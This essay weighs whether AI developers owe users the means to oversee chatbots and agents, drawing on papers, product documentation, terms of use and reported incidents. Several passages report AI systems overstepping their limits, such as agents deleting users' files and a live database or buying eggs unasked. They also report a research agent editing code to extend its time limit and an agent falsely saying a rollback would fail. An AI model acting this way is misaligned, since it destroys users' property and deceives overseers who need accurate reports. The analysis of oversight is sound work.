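# Should AI developers be obligated to equip users to oversee the models they use?

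## What it means for an ordinary user to oversee a model

A user oversees an AI model by noticing when it has gone wrong and correcting, redirecting or stopping it. The models discussed here are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Companies sell them as chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini) and, increasingly, as agents that carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says a billion people use it every week. It encourages users to verify important information against reliable sources, and Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?* warns them not to rely on Claude as their only source of truth. People disagree about whether the companies also owe users the means to check what the models tell them.

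### Developers, deployers and users

A developer is the company that trains a model and decides what its interface shows and allows. A deployer is an organisation that uses a developer's model in its own work or product (the EU's AI Act has its own definition). An ordinary user is someone who uses a model but has no special training in AI and has not been appointed to supervise it.

When someone opens ChatGPT at home, only a developer and a user are involved. At work, more companies can be involved. For example, firms can use Breeze, a product from the business-software company HubSpot, to build agents on OpenAI's models. OpenAI is the developer, and HubSpot and the firm are both deployers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) points out that in such an arrangement the platform cannot foresee every use and the firm cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. If the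 agent has no stop button, its user may not know which of the three companies left it out.

Much of the literature on human oversight concerns designated overseers rather than ordinary users. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) covers high-risk settings such as hospitals and defines oversight as a deliberate activity for which an organisation designates people, trains them and gives them a place in its structure. This definition includes a senior radiologist who audits an AI tool's reading of head scans, but not a person asking a chatbot about a rash. The paper also sets two conditions for stepping in: the overseer must understand enough to recognise when action is needed, and must have the power to take it. Both conditions apply to the person with the rash too. According to the paper, giving people responsibility without that power creates only an illusion of human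 control.

### Oversight and control

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight, two terms that writers on AI policy often use interchangeably. Control is operational, takes place before or while a system runs, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight either reviews what the system has done or operates at the level of policy, and it aims to detect failures, repair them and give people reasons to avoid future ones. A user who sets a spending limit before an agent goes shopping is exercising control, and a user who sends back a finished report with the mistakes marked is exercising oversight. Watching the agent shop is what Manheim and Homewood call active oversight, which becomes control when the user steps in.

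The distinction between noticing a model's mistake and stopping the model suits a company with a compliance office better than it suits an individual user. A user who notices that the model has put the wrong flight in the basket also has to stop it, so the term "user oversight" covers both tasks.

More importantly, Manheim and Homewood argue that all oversight rests on "the ability to detect failures". Instruments can supply some of that ability. Their example is the speedometer, which gives a driver a better gauge of speed than the senses do. Any part of an AI product that helps a user detect or correct misbehaviour, such as a reasoning summary, a confidence display or a stop button, is an oversight feature. Manheim and Homewood doubt that instruments always suffice, because some systems act faster than a person can react, and others make changes (to complex software, for instance) whose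 effects even the software's developers often fail to understand.

### What can go wrong

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects 695 incidents from two public repositories in which an AI product, from simple chatbots to autonomous agents, failed someone who was using or encountering it. The incidents are useful as examples, but their counts cannot show how common each failure is because they reflect what journalists and others chose to report.

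Factual error is the plainest kind of misbehaviour. Apple's notification feature once produced a summary naming a darts player as champion before the final had taken place. An invented source is harder to spot because it looks like a real one. ChatGPT has invented entire Guardian articles, including bylines. A model departs from instructions when it does something other than what the user asked, or more than the user asked. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. An unreported failure is a mistake that the model's output doesn't disclose. Lovable, a tool that builds websites from a description, wrote a login check with the logic backwards, so it admitted the people it should have blocked. More than 170 released applications had the flaw.

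Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. For example, a chatbot might call a business plan excellent despite an obvious flaw. Developers treat this tendency as something to tune. OpenAI describes its GPT-5.6 Sol model as offering a correction "when simply agreeing wouldn't be useful".

Some of these failures are easier to notice than others. The egg purchase appears on a card statement. A false reference may get past several professional readers, as one did in an A$440,000 report that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for an Australian government department. An academic outside the firm caught it after publication. Flattery is even harder to notice, because it gives the user no unpleasant surprise that would prompt a second look.

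Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without looking for other evidence, or despite contrary evidence already in hand. Overreliance is accepting a model's output when it is wrong. The two often occur together, but someone who never checks a pocket calculator shows automation bias and rarely accepts a wrong answer. People can also overrely on a chatbot after checking its answer carefully, if a fluent mistake still convinces them. Gaube and colleagues describe the goal as appropriate reliance, which means intervening when outputs are wrong and leaving them alone when they are right, so more suspicion alone is not the remedy. Intervening also becomes harder as systems improve, because the person who must eventually take over is less prepared to do so, as Wang and colleagues note, drawing on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*.

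### How a model gets to an answer or an action

A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens, and all the text so far influences the next token. A reasoning model first generates a reasoning trace, in which it tries approaches and works through intermediate steps, and then generates the answer with the trace as part of its input. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* explains how programmers can set a budget for the tokens Claude generates before it starts the final answer.

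Users often read a summary of a model's reasoning trace rather than the trace itself. Anthropic first showed users the raw trace, partly so that they could check answers more easily. For its later Claude 4 models, it switched to a summary written by a different model. Developers withhold the raw text partly to keep rivals from copying it. A user who checks an answer this way therefore relies on the summary matching the trace and on the trace being faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the answer.

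An agent runs a model in a loop. The user states a goal, and the model generates a first action, such as a click or a command. Software around the model executes that action and adds the result to the model's input, and the model generates the next one, until it produces a message that the task is finished. To help customers choose between a chat assistant and an agent, OpenAI recommends Chat for questions and quick edits, and Work for tasks with several steps. The more steps an agent takes between messages, the less a user sees. In one case collected by Wang and colleagues, a user asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent to tidy a desktop and could not tell which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. Staufer and colleagues use a five-level scale on which the user's role changes from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and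 observer. They place chat assistants mostly on the first three levels and browser agents on the last two.

Preference training happens before developers release the product, and it shapes what both kinds of model tend to produce. In its common form, people compare two responses to the same request and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each response a score that predicts those choices. The prediction usually depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores predict an even split, and a gap of one point predicts that about 73 per cent of people will prefer the higher-scoring response. The developers then adjust the main model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Sometimes another model makes the comparisons instead of people. Either way, the training rewards the responses the judges prefer, which are usually accurate and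 helpful but may not be.

### What products offer in late 2026

The most basic feature for overseeing a model's answers is the disclaimer. Source links are more useful because they give users somewhere to check, but Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps* says that not every response has them. Asking the model to explain itself is a poor substitute, since Gemini can misrepresent how it works, including how it cites sources, according to Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps*. Claude's users can open a section that shows the model's thinking, and Anthropic recommends doing so for verification. But Anthropic hides the thinking text from businesses that build on Claude 5 and later models unless they request a summary, so their customers may see none.

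Confidence displays are less standard. Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, a case study in interface design, describes a double-check button that highlighted Gemini's statements in green or orange according to how similar they were to material in Google search. This measures agreement with the web but doesn't directly measure calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct.

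Agents come with more controls for oversight. An approval prompt asks the user to permit the next action, and OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings for when one appears, from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", which OpenAI labels as carrying elevated risk. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* says the company's agent will ask before it creates, changes, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. ChatGPT's cloud browser, which operates websites for the user from a remote computer, asks by default before visiting each new site. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says the browser is also designed to request confirmation before a payment or booking, and that users can take over at any point. The same page tells users to check web addresses and screenshots, and to stop the task if the agent opens the wrong site. It also says the task can continue with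 the user's phone switched off, which means the agent can act while nobody is checking the screenshots.

Two surveys indicate how widespread such features are. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026. Staufer and colleagues covered 30 agents as of the end of 2025.

| Feature | Agents offering it | Survey |
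|---|---|---|
| Limits on what the agent can reach | 16 of 21 | Wang and colleagues |
| Approval prompts | 15 of 21 | Wang and colleagues |
| Rules the user writes | 14 of 21 | Wang and colleagues |
| Documented pause or stop | 20 of 30 | Staufer and colleagues |
| Detailed record of actions with visible reasoning | 10 of 30 | Staufer and colleagues |
| Summarised reasoning only | 6 of 30 | Staufer and colleagues |
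| Live "watch mode" for critical actions | 5 of 30 | Staufer and colleagues |

Neither set of figures shows that the features work. Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and demonstrations and did not test the agents' behaviour, and the products that Wang, Li and Tian name are mostly tools for programmers, not ordinary users. User-written rules are often plain-language instructions, like the custom instructions in a chatbot. The model itself has to follow them, so a prohibition written this way is much weaker than a technical block on a folder.

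Finally, Google's *Gemini Apps FAQ* invites users to rate responses as good or bad, and Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* says that trained teams review the feedback users send. Any effect a rating has is on a later model, not on the answer already on the screen.

### What "obligated" can mean

A developer's obligation to equip its users may be moral, meaning that it owes them this whether or not anyone can enforce it. The obligation may be professional, meaning that the field expects it of competent members. Microsoft's design guidelines, for example, advise designers to help users understand how often a system may make mistakes, to give them access to an explanation of its behaviour, and to let them customise that behaviour globally. Such customisation is one form of steerability, the degree to which a user can change how a model behaves through settings or instructions.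 A designer who ignores these guidelines risks criticism from colleagues but not a fine. Or the obligation may be legal, meaning that a regulator or court can impose consequences. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk AI systems.

Legal requirements, published guidance and moral duties can differ in practice. A company that hides every sign of how often its model errs might break no law, yet disregard published guidance and wrong the user who trusted it. Someone can also believe firmly that developers have a moral duty to equip users for oversight and still oppose a statute, perhaps because it would require today's approval prompts just as they become unsuitable for newer agents.

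There are three competing positions on this question. The first is that developers have a duty to give users effective ways to notice a model's errors and act on them. The second, which opposes the first most directly, is that safety should not depend on users at all, so developers must build models and safeguards that work even when nobody is checking. The third is that developers should be free to offer, change or drop user controls according to what their customers want.

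## The case for a duty on developers

People who think developers owe users the means to oversee a model complain that companies tell users to check a model's work, then sell them products that make checking hard. When OpenAI launched an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told customers "you're always in control", because the agent would ask permission before consequential actions and they could interrupt it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, treats that promise as typical of the mistaken belief that placing a person beside an agent enables them to supervise it.

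Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) put the complaint more bluntly in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They write that guidelines and interface messages urge users to "audit" outputs and "double-check" for mistakes, but the mechanisms for doing so are "virtually absent". They add that an agent's user has to get a task done and supervise the agent doing it at the same time. Passi is an author of both works, so they aren't independent assessments.

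### What a user needs in order to oversee an agent

Passi and Singh attribute the difficulty to the discretion users give an agent. A user who sets a goal also leaves the agent to judge how to reach it. The agent turns the goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and it can go wrong at either step. During tests of the AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI, some experiments exceeded the time limit its users had set. The agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit when it should have made the experiments faster.

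According to Passi and Singh, overseeing such a system requires knowledge, observation, control and intervention. Knowledge means having a realistic idea of what the agent can do, where it tends to fail and what its controls are for. Observation means seeing and interpreting the agent's intermediate steps, assumptions and tool use as well as its final output. Control means being able to direct the work, for example by limiting which files the agent can open or which actions it can take without confirmation. Intervention means pausing, redirecting or shutting down the agent, or reversing its actions, before an error compounds.

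Intervention depends on knowledge, observation and control. A stop button is of little use to someone who can't tell that the agent is deleting the wrong folder. Yet in the products Passi and Singh observed, developers focused on intervention and sometimes control, and neglected the other two. They say this is because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done, and because the market rewards agents that finish tasks seamlessly over agents whose work users can inspect.

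They do not count products, but the survey by Staufer and colleagues partly supports their finding: twice as many agents had a documented way to stop them as had a detailed record with visible reasoning. "Virtually absent" is too strong, because some agents keep such records. A better complaint is that many of the features users have are of little use without the missing ones.

Simply showing users more would not fix this. Passi and Singh cite a study in which Magentic-One, a team of five cooperating agents, was asked which two US presidential birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, and anyone auditing the answer would have had to read 7,230 words to check the names of two cities.

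### What the two papers recommend

Passi and Singh therefore ask builders to be selective. Users should be able to click on part of an output and see the steps behind it. They should have practical settings for limiting an agent, with guidance on what each setting does. The product should also tailor what it shows to the task and the person, giving detailed records to an expert doing high-stakes work and alerts and simple summaries to a novice.

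They recommend that an organisation deploying an agent secure access to logs and the right to an independent review before anything goes wrong. It should give overseers time, training and the authority to halt the agent. It should also arrange checks above the individual user, such as team reviews and audits.

Mitchell and colleagues go further and want developers to give the overseer's needs as much weight as the agent's capability. They argue that developers now judge agents largely by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat oversight as a separate matter. They sort possible remedies into six categories.

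| Category | Examples | Who would mainly supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The user records a view before seeing the agent's; the agent waits for explicit verification before a consequential step | Developer |
| Decision design | The agent presents related changes together for review; software checks whatever needs no judgement | Developer, with deployers adding second reviewers |
| Behavioural monitoring | Software detects when reviews get shorter but approvals stay as frequent; planted errors test whether the user catches them | Developer, with deployers acting on the results |
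| Training and exercises | Users practise the task without AI and learn to notice their own lapses of attention | Deployer |
| Workload and scheduling | Enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, shared shifts | Deployer |
| Role design | The overseer has the right expertise and gains nothing from approving | Deployer |

Many of these ideas come from earlier research on automation, and a few are new. Mitchell and colleagues did not test them together on an agent, so the table lists candidates. They also concede that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, and that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance.

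Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will simply adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while the plan is still running. They also argue that better logs and explanations would not solve the problem, since explanations can be wrong and logs do not relieve fatigue. They worry that long use erodes the skills needed for oversight, and that training on tired users' approvals could make later models worse.

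### The argument as premises

Neither paper sets out its moral argument formally. A reconstruction might run as follows.

1. Developers assign users the task of checking.
2. Only developers can build the means of checking.
3. Developers profit when users rely on their models.
4. Only the user knows what the user wanted, so nobody else can take over all of the checking.
5. Whoever assigns a task that only they can make possible ought to make it possible.
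6. So developers ought to give users the means of checking.

Developers assign users the task of overseeing the models they use. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require people to evaluate output for accuracy before using or sharing it, and to accept that they rely on it at their sole risk. Where the law allows, OpenAI caps its liability at the greater of $100 or what the user paid over the previous 12 months. For agents, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users "responsible for providing oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". That includes giving clear instructions, setting limits and reviewing what the agent does and sends. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, users should not rely on outputs or actions without independently confirming their accuracy. Loyal Agents, a project that compares developers' terms, finds that xAI's consumer terms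 for its Grok chatbot also hold users responsible and have them use it at their sole risk.

A lawyer might reply that such clauses only determine who bears a loss and don't assign tasks to the user. That is a fair reading of Anthropic's wording, but it fits OpenAI's clause on agents less well, because that clause lists the user's tasks. Even if the clauses only allocate losses, a user who bears the loss from a missed error has good reason to want the means of catching it.

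The claim that only developers can build the means of oversight is false as stated. Users can check some of a model's work without the developer's help by looking up a date in an encyclopaedia, asking a pharmacist or reading a card statement. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model can add its own safeguards and, as Loyal Agents points out, accept duties to its customers that the model's developer has not accepted.

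But only the developer can provide some means of oversight. When ChatGPT operates a browser on a remote computer, OpenAI decides what the record of its actions contains and whether the stop button halts it. OpenAI's contract also limits the tools that outsiders can build, because it forbids consumers to reverse engineer its models or extract output automatically. Someone who wrote a tool to collect a friend's ChatGPT answers and check every reference would probably break the second rule. So the premise supports a narrower duty, covering what only the developer can show or let the user change.

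Profit is harder to assess. Romain Huet, OpenAI's head of developer experience, told The Deep View that ChatGPT's users could now delegate more complex tasks to products such as ChatGPT Work, the company's agent for longer projects. The agent can run for hours at a time, and OpenAI bills for it by usage, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI pairs its GPT-5.6 public rollout with ChatGPT Work*. OpenAI therefore earns from delegation, but it doesn't necessarily earn more when delegation goes unchecked, because users who can check an agent might trust it with more work.

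Profit alone also does not create a duty. A knife maker profits from cooks but does not owe them lessons. Developers' profit is more relevant to deciding who should pay. If someone has to bear the cost of making delegation safe enough, it seems fairer to charge the company that sells the delegation than to leave each user to manage without help.

The fourth premise is strongest for agents acting on personal wishes. A safeguard can block a payment to a known fraudster, but it can't detect that a traveller wanted the Tuesday flight because of a funeral. Mitchell and colleagues argue that flexible systems will always have some failures, because they serve people whose needs differ and sometimes conflict. Users are less able to check matters of fact. A person asks a chatbot about a rash because they don't know the answer, and a doctor or the developer's own tests are more likely to catch a mistake.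 The premise therefore supports giving users a say over goals, spending and permissions, but not making them responsible for checking medical advice or computer code.

### Does assigning a task create a duty to make it possible?

The argument depends most on its fifth premise, the step from assigning a task to enabling it. In *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*, the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven calls the underlying idea meta-task responsibility, a higher-order responsibility to ensure that people can fulfil their ordinary ones. If a clerk has to make payments on Friday, the clerk and relevant others must make sure before Friday that this is possible, and must not prevent it. Designers, likewise, must not make it impossible for users to meet their obligations.

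*Designing for Responsibility* (Sattlegger, Van Den Hoven and Bharosa, 2022) applies the idea to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 to 2019, the tax authorities used a learning algorithm to select benefit applications for officials to check for fraud. The officials saw a total risk score but not the reasons for it, so they had no independent grounds for doubting the model. The authorities wrongly forced families to repay tens of thousands of euros over small errors such as missing signatures. Sattlegger and colleagues conclude that the design undermined the officials' ability to take responsibility for their decisions.

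The case supports the principle, but a chatbot user's situation is different. The tax authorities built the model, employed the officials and ordered them to use it, whereas a chatbot user has agreed to a contract and can stop using the product.

Van den Hoven assigns meta-task responsibility to users as well as designers. Rooksby (2009), in *How to be a responsible slave*, objects to assigning it to users. An ordinary employee can't find bugs that even a system's designers can't rule out, so holding each user responsible for the system's soundness would demand the impossible. She assigns the responsibility to the group as a whole, which should then divide it fairly and in a way that promotes good outcomes. Her objection supports moving work away from users, but it concerns groups whose members have agreed to a joint task, which is a doubtful description of OpenAI and its customers.

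A further difficulty is that, if it is wrong to give people a task without the means to do it, a developer can correct that wrong without equipping users. Instead of supplying the means, it can take the task back by checking the output itself and paying when the checks fail. *Meaningful human control* (2021) sets out a rule with the same structure: a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability. A developer could satisfy this rule by raising the user's ability or by lowering the user's responsibility.

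Under this principle, it is therefore wrong to leave users with the job of oversight and its risks but without the means to do it. The principle alone does not require developers to equip users, so the argument also needs the fourth premise to establish that duty. A developer cannot take back the job of judging whether the agent did what a particular user wanted, so it has to equip the user to judge that. When the question is whether a drug dose is right, the developer can either equip the user to check or take back the job.

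A developer might argue that the user took responsibility for the action by approving it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rejects the equivalent argument for organisations that use agents. In its example, a reviewer who receives three hundred proposals a day from a loan-servicing agent approves the freezing of customers' accounts. According to the book, the organisation is still responsible for the frozen accounts, and the approvals are evidence that its oversight design failed. The book calls such a reviewer a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a person who absorbs the blame for a failure they had no power to prevent. It also acknowledges that no court has yet divided responsibility between an agent's principal and its reviewer.

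### Features, or oversight that works

A duty to provide features would be easy to enforce, since anyone can see whether a product has a stop button. But a developer could easily meet the duty in full by adding a prompt to every action and still leave users approving requests they don't understand, the outcome Passi and Singh complain about.

A duty to make oversight work would avoid that, but no developer fully controls whether oversight works. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) counts causal power over the system, epistemic access (being able to know what is going on) and self-control among the conditions of effective oversight. A developer can supply the power and much of the knowledge, but it can't make a tired user read a confirmation screen.

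The more defensible version lies between the two, and would oblige developers to test their features on ordinary users and change the ones that don't help. The test could use the planted errors that Mitchell and colleagues recommend, which they call canaries. Before release, a developer would put known mistakes into an agent's work and count how many of them users catch with and without the feature. Neither paper offers a pass mark. If a new display raised the share of caught errors from two in ten to four in ten, users would still miss most mistakes, and a developer and a critic could disagree about whether the duty had been met.

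### Developers alone, or developers and deployers

The four factual premises refer only to developers and, taken alone, put the whole duty on them. Both papers argue for sharing it, because a developer can design a good review screen, but only an employer can give a nurse the time to read it.

If developers and deployers share the duty of oversight, each may leave the work to the other. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the EU's AI Act allows this, because it requires providers of high-risk systems to design them for oversight and specify the measures, but does not require deployers to put those measures into practice. Contracts can also pass the work to customers. OpenAI's *Business terms* make the business customer solely responsible for evaluating output, "including by utilizing human review as appropriate".

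When a person uses a chatbot at home, there is no deployer to share the duty. Nobody schedules breaks, trains the user or negotiates access to logs. Role design fails completely, because the person who wants the result also has to approve it. Of the six categories, only strategic friction, decision design and parts of behavioural monitoring still apply.

The products reflect this difference between institutions and individual users. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* reports that administrators at businesses and universities can centrally decide which tools the agent connects to and what actions it can take, and that a separate interface is meant to let them oversee conversations and actions at scale. Someone using the agent at home relies on their own permission settings and attention.

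A defender of the shared version could answer that the developer is also the deployer when someone uses an agent at home, since it decides how the agent reaches the user and on what terms. The developer would then take on the parts of the deployer's share that make sense for one person, such as short practice exercises, a readable record after something goes wrong, or a second automated check before a large payment. Behavioural monitoring would be less suitable at home. Timing how long people spend on reviews already raises a privacy problem when an employer does it, and at home the company doing the timing would also be selling the agent. If developers do not take on this extra share, a person at home has the same duty to oversee the agent as a business customer but much less help.

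## The case that safety should not depend on users

Some people would rather spare users the job of supervising an agent than give them better tools for it. They think a developer owes its users a safe model, much as a lift manufacturer owes passengers a lift whose cable they never have to inspect. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, apply this view to the notice that tells ChatGPT's users to check important information. They argue that the notice "subtly shifts the verification burden onto users" of a product whose confident tone encourages belief. If a product is so misleading that it needs a warning, they would question the product before the person it misled, though they think courts rightly penalised lawyers who cited false information from AI.

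### Blame without control

Part of the case concerns who takes the blame when supervision fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its name from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person takes the blame for a failure beyond their control, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks the Los Angeles Times ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish accepts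 that the operators made the accident worse. She objects that the designers of the control room escaped blame, as did the managers who had known for weeks about a clogging pipe and kept the reactor running.

Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its display indicated that no dose had gone out, so technicians delivered more. The blame fell on the manufacturer. Elish suggests several reasons, including that the public heard about the accidents only after months of inquiry, and that the technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain.

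People who want developers to equip users should worry that inadequate tools may expose those users to unfair blame. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked the reading they needed, but because they had alarms, other readings and switches, it was easy to believe they should have coped. Nobody would blame an agent's user who could see none of its work, but giving that user a reasoning summary and a stop button could make them look careless after a failure, even if the summary showed them too little to act on.

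Users may also blame themselves. Alexey Grigorev, who lost data to Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, told Fortune (2026) that he hoped people would "learn from mistakes I made" and build safeguards into their work. He fits Elish's description only in part, because he had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island did. Claude Code has settings that let users decide when it must ask permission.

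### Oversight as an excuse

Human oversight can also make a bad system look acceptable. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Of these, 20 restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and 7 require "meaningful" human involvement. All of them rely on people to tell good algorithmic advice from bad, but most of the research he reviews finds that people can't do this reliably. Checking is difficult because an agency adopts an algorithm for predicting better than its staff, then asks the same staff to check its predictions.

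Green argues that such policies fail to help and also do harm, because they give officials and the public a reason to accept systems they would otherwise reject. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence under appeal because, it said, the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this reasoning circular. There is no point in consulting a score that can't change a sentence. If the score can change one, its accuracy matters, and the court required discretion because it doubted that accuracy. He thinks the court should have kept judges from using the scores until the scores improved.

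His other main example is from Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a clearly wrong facial recognition match. The police chief and representatives of all three companies behind the system blamed the officers. The chief spoke of "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

Green writes mostly about officials with power over other people, whereas chatbot users mostly make decisions for themselves. But his reasoning applies to a developer that would release an agent only if a user were watching it. The user's presence is a poor reason to release the agent if nobody has shown that user oversight works.

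Green would still allow human oversight, but he would make agencies justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the people overseeing it can do what the plan expects of them, and then win public approval before using it. This is close to the duty to test oversight features on users before release. His argument therefore counts against untested oversight, not against equipping users.

### Remove the hazard, guard against it, then warn

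Safety engineers rely on users only for the risks that other measures leave. The European Union's Machinery Regulation sets out three steps that manufacturers must take "in the order given": eliminate hazards or minimise them through safe design, add protective measures against the remaining risks, and inform users of whatever risk is left. ISO (2003), the international standards body, justifies this order in a machine safety standard by noting that features inherent to a machine are likely to remain effective, whereas guards may fail and people may not follow instructions. The CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, the US version for workplaces, ranks five kinds of measure on the same principle. The highest-ranked need little human action, while the lowest, protective equipment, works only if workers use it "correctly and consistently".

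A recent accident shows how the order might apply to an agent. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* that William Baude of the University of Chicago had asked Claude to renumber pages and lost his syllabus and a year of lecture notes.

- **Remove the hazard.** Renumbering pages doesn't require deleting files. The agent could work on a copy, and the software around the model could refuse every delete command.
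- **Guard against it.** If the agent must be able to delete, the software could move files to a bin for 30 days, or block any command that affects more files than the task needs.
- **Warn.** The product could display a notice that the agent may delete files, or an approval prompt. The prompt is better than the notice because the agent has to wait, but it protects only users who read and understand it.

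Baude recovered his files through Dropbox, so a guard did work, but it came from a different company.

The case for putting warnings last is stronger when agents act quickly. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* describes how Cursor, a coding agent running on a Claude model, took nine seconds in April 2026 to delete the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a developer's account of a similar loss with Claude Code. A stop button might have saved some of those files if the developer had been watching and had immediately understood what was happening, but it could hardly have helped PocketOS. The PocketOS case also shows that backups offer little protection if the agent can delete them.

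Replit, which makes another coding agent, responded to an accident by changing its product. In July 2025 its agent deleted a live database during a test by the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent not to proceed without approval. According to Fortune (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that this "should never be possible". The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, so that everyday work would not put live data at risk, and improved its rollback system to guard against the remaining risk. It also began work on a planning-only mode. Users would have to choose that mode, but none of these changes depends on their watching the agent more closely.

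The order is harder to follow when the user wants the same capability that creates the hazard. Someone who asks an agent to clear out a folder needs it to delete files. False answers from chatbots are an even harder case, because a developer can make them rarer but can't remove a model's ability to produce them. The developer could make the chatbot refuse to discuss a topic such as rashes, but users would then lose the correct answers too.

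### Who would check instead

If users stopped supervising, developers would have to do much more. Before release, they could run an agent thousands of times on disposable files and count how often it destroyed something. After release, they could look for warning signs, such as users restoring files just after the agent finished. Ordinary programs could block dangerous commands, and a second model could compare each planned action with the user's request faster than any person could. Trained overseers, like those Gaube and colleagues describe in hospitals, could review the cases these checks flag.

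Outsiders would then test the developer's claims. Subramanian (2026), in *A UX Design Perspective on Improving AI Safety*, argues that AI companies should have a legal duty of care, publish data on how often their safeguards fail, and give regulators and independent evaluators access to more detailed evidence. She writes mainly about companion chatbots. From January 2027, a Washington State law will require companies that offer these chatbots to describe their self-harm protocols and report how many crisis referrals they made, but not how often their safeguards failed.

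These substitutes are all imperfect. Tests can't reproduce every folder on every computer, and a second model may miss the same problems as the first. Overseers who review flagged sessions may have to read private conversations. Auditors can examine only what they are given access to, and even experts find it increasingly hard to monitor models' reasoning. Training doesn't fully solve the problem either. Green notes that it reduces automation bias without eliminating it, and much of his evidence concerns professionals such as judges and police officers.

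The better reason for moving oversight from users to developers is that developers can correct a fault for everyone who uses the model. A user who catches an agent deleting the wrong folder saves only that folder.

### What users would still have to do

A developer can both build a safe product and equip its users. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires both. Most machines must have an emergency stop, and users must be able to test safety functions where applicable. Where relevant, machines with some autonomy must communicate what they are going to do and why. Yet emergency stops must be "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". The regulation also calls for designs that avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration".

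Suppose an automated check blocks 90 of every 100 harmful actions by an agent, and users catch 30% of the rest. Seven get through instead of ten. But a developer willing to let ten through could weaken the check until it blocked only 86, and count on users to catch about four of the other 14. If users caught none, all 14 would get through. Under the backup rule, developers can avoid this by meeting their safety target without counting on users, and then adding oversight features on top.

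Even with safeguards, users also have to judge for themselves whether the agent did what they wanted. If someone asks an agent to delete old drafts, and it moves them to a bin where they can be recovered, the user doesn't have to watch it work. But they still have to notice that a draft they needed is missing before the bin is emptied, and an email sent to the wrong person can't be recovered this way.

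Finally, users who can't check anything have to take the developer's word for what happened. Replit's agent deleted the database and then reported that a rollback would not work. Lemkin recovered the data manually, which he could do only because he had access to the means of recovery. He told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's account. An outside auditor could establish how often such agents fail, but would be unlikely to investigate one person's missing files. Public knowledge of these failures also depends on users. Baude, Lemkin and PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, all publicised their own losses.

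### Whether oversight features must reduce liability

Someone could accept all these replies and still fear that every new oversight feature will give developers an excuse. After an accident, the developer could point out that the user had a stop button and didn't press it. OpenAI's terms already make users responsible for overseeing its agents.

Lawmakers could try to stop developers from shifting liability to users by writing the duty in two parts. Developers would have to provide oversight features tested on ordinary users. The law would also bar them from citing those features, or a user's failure to use them well, to reduce their liability for harm that a safer design would have prevented. Tort law already distinguishes defective designs from inadequate warnings, so courts would not find the idea strange.

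Such a rule would still reward developers for useful features. If a clearer record of an agent's actions helped users catch mistakes, the developer would have less harm to pay for, but a prompt that served only to shift blame would save it no money.

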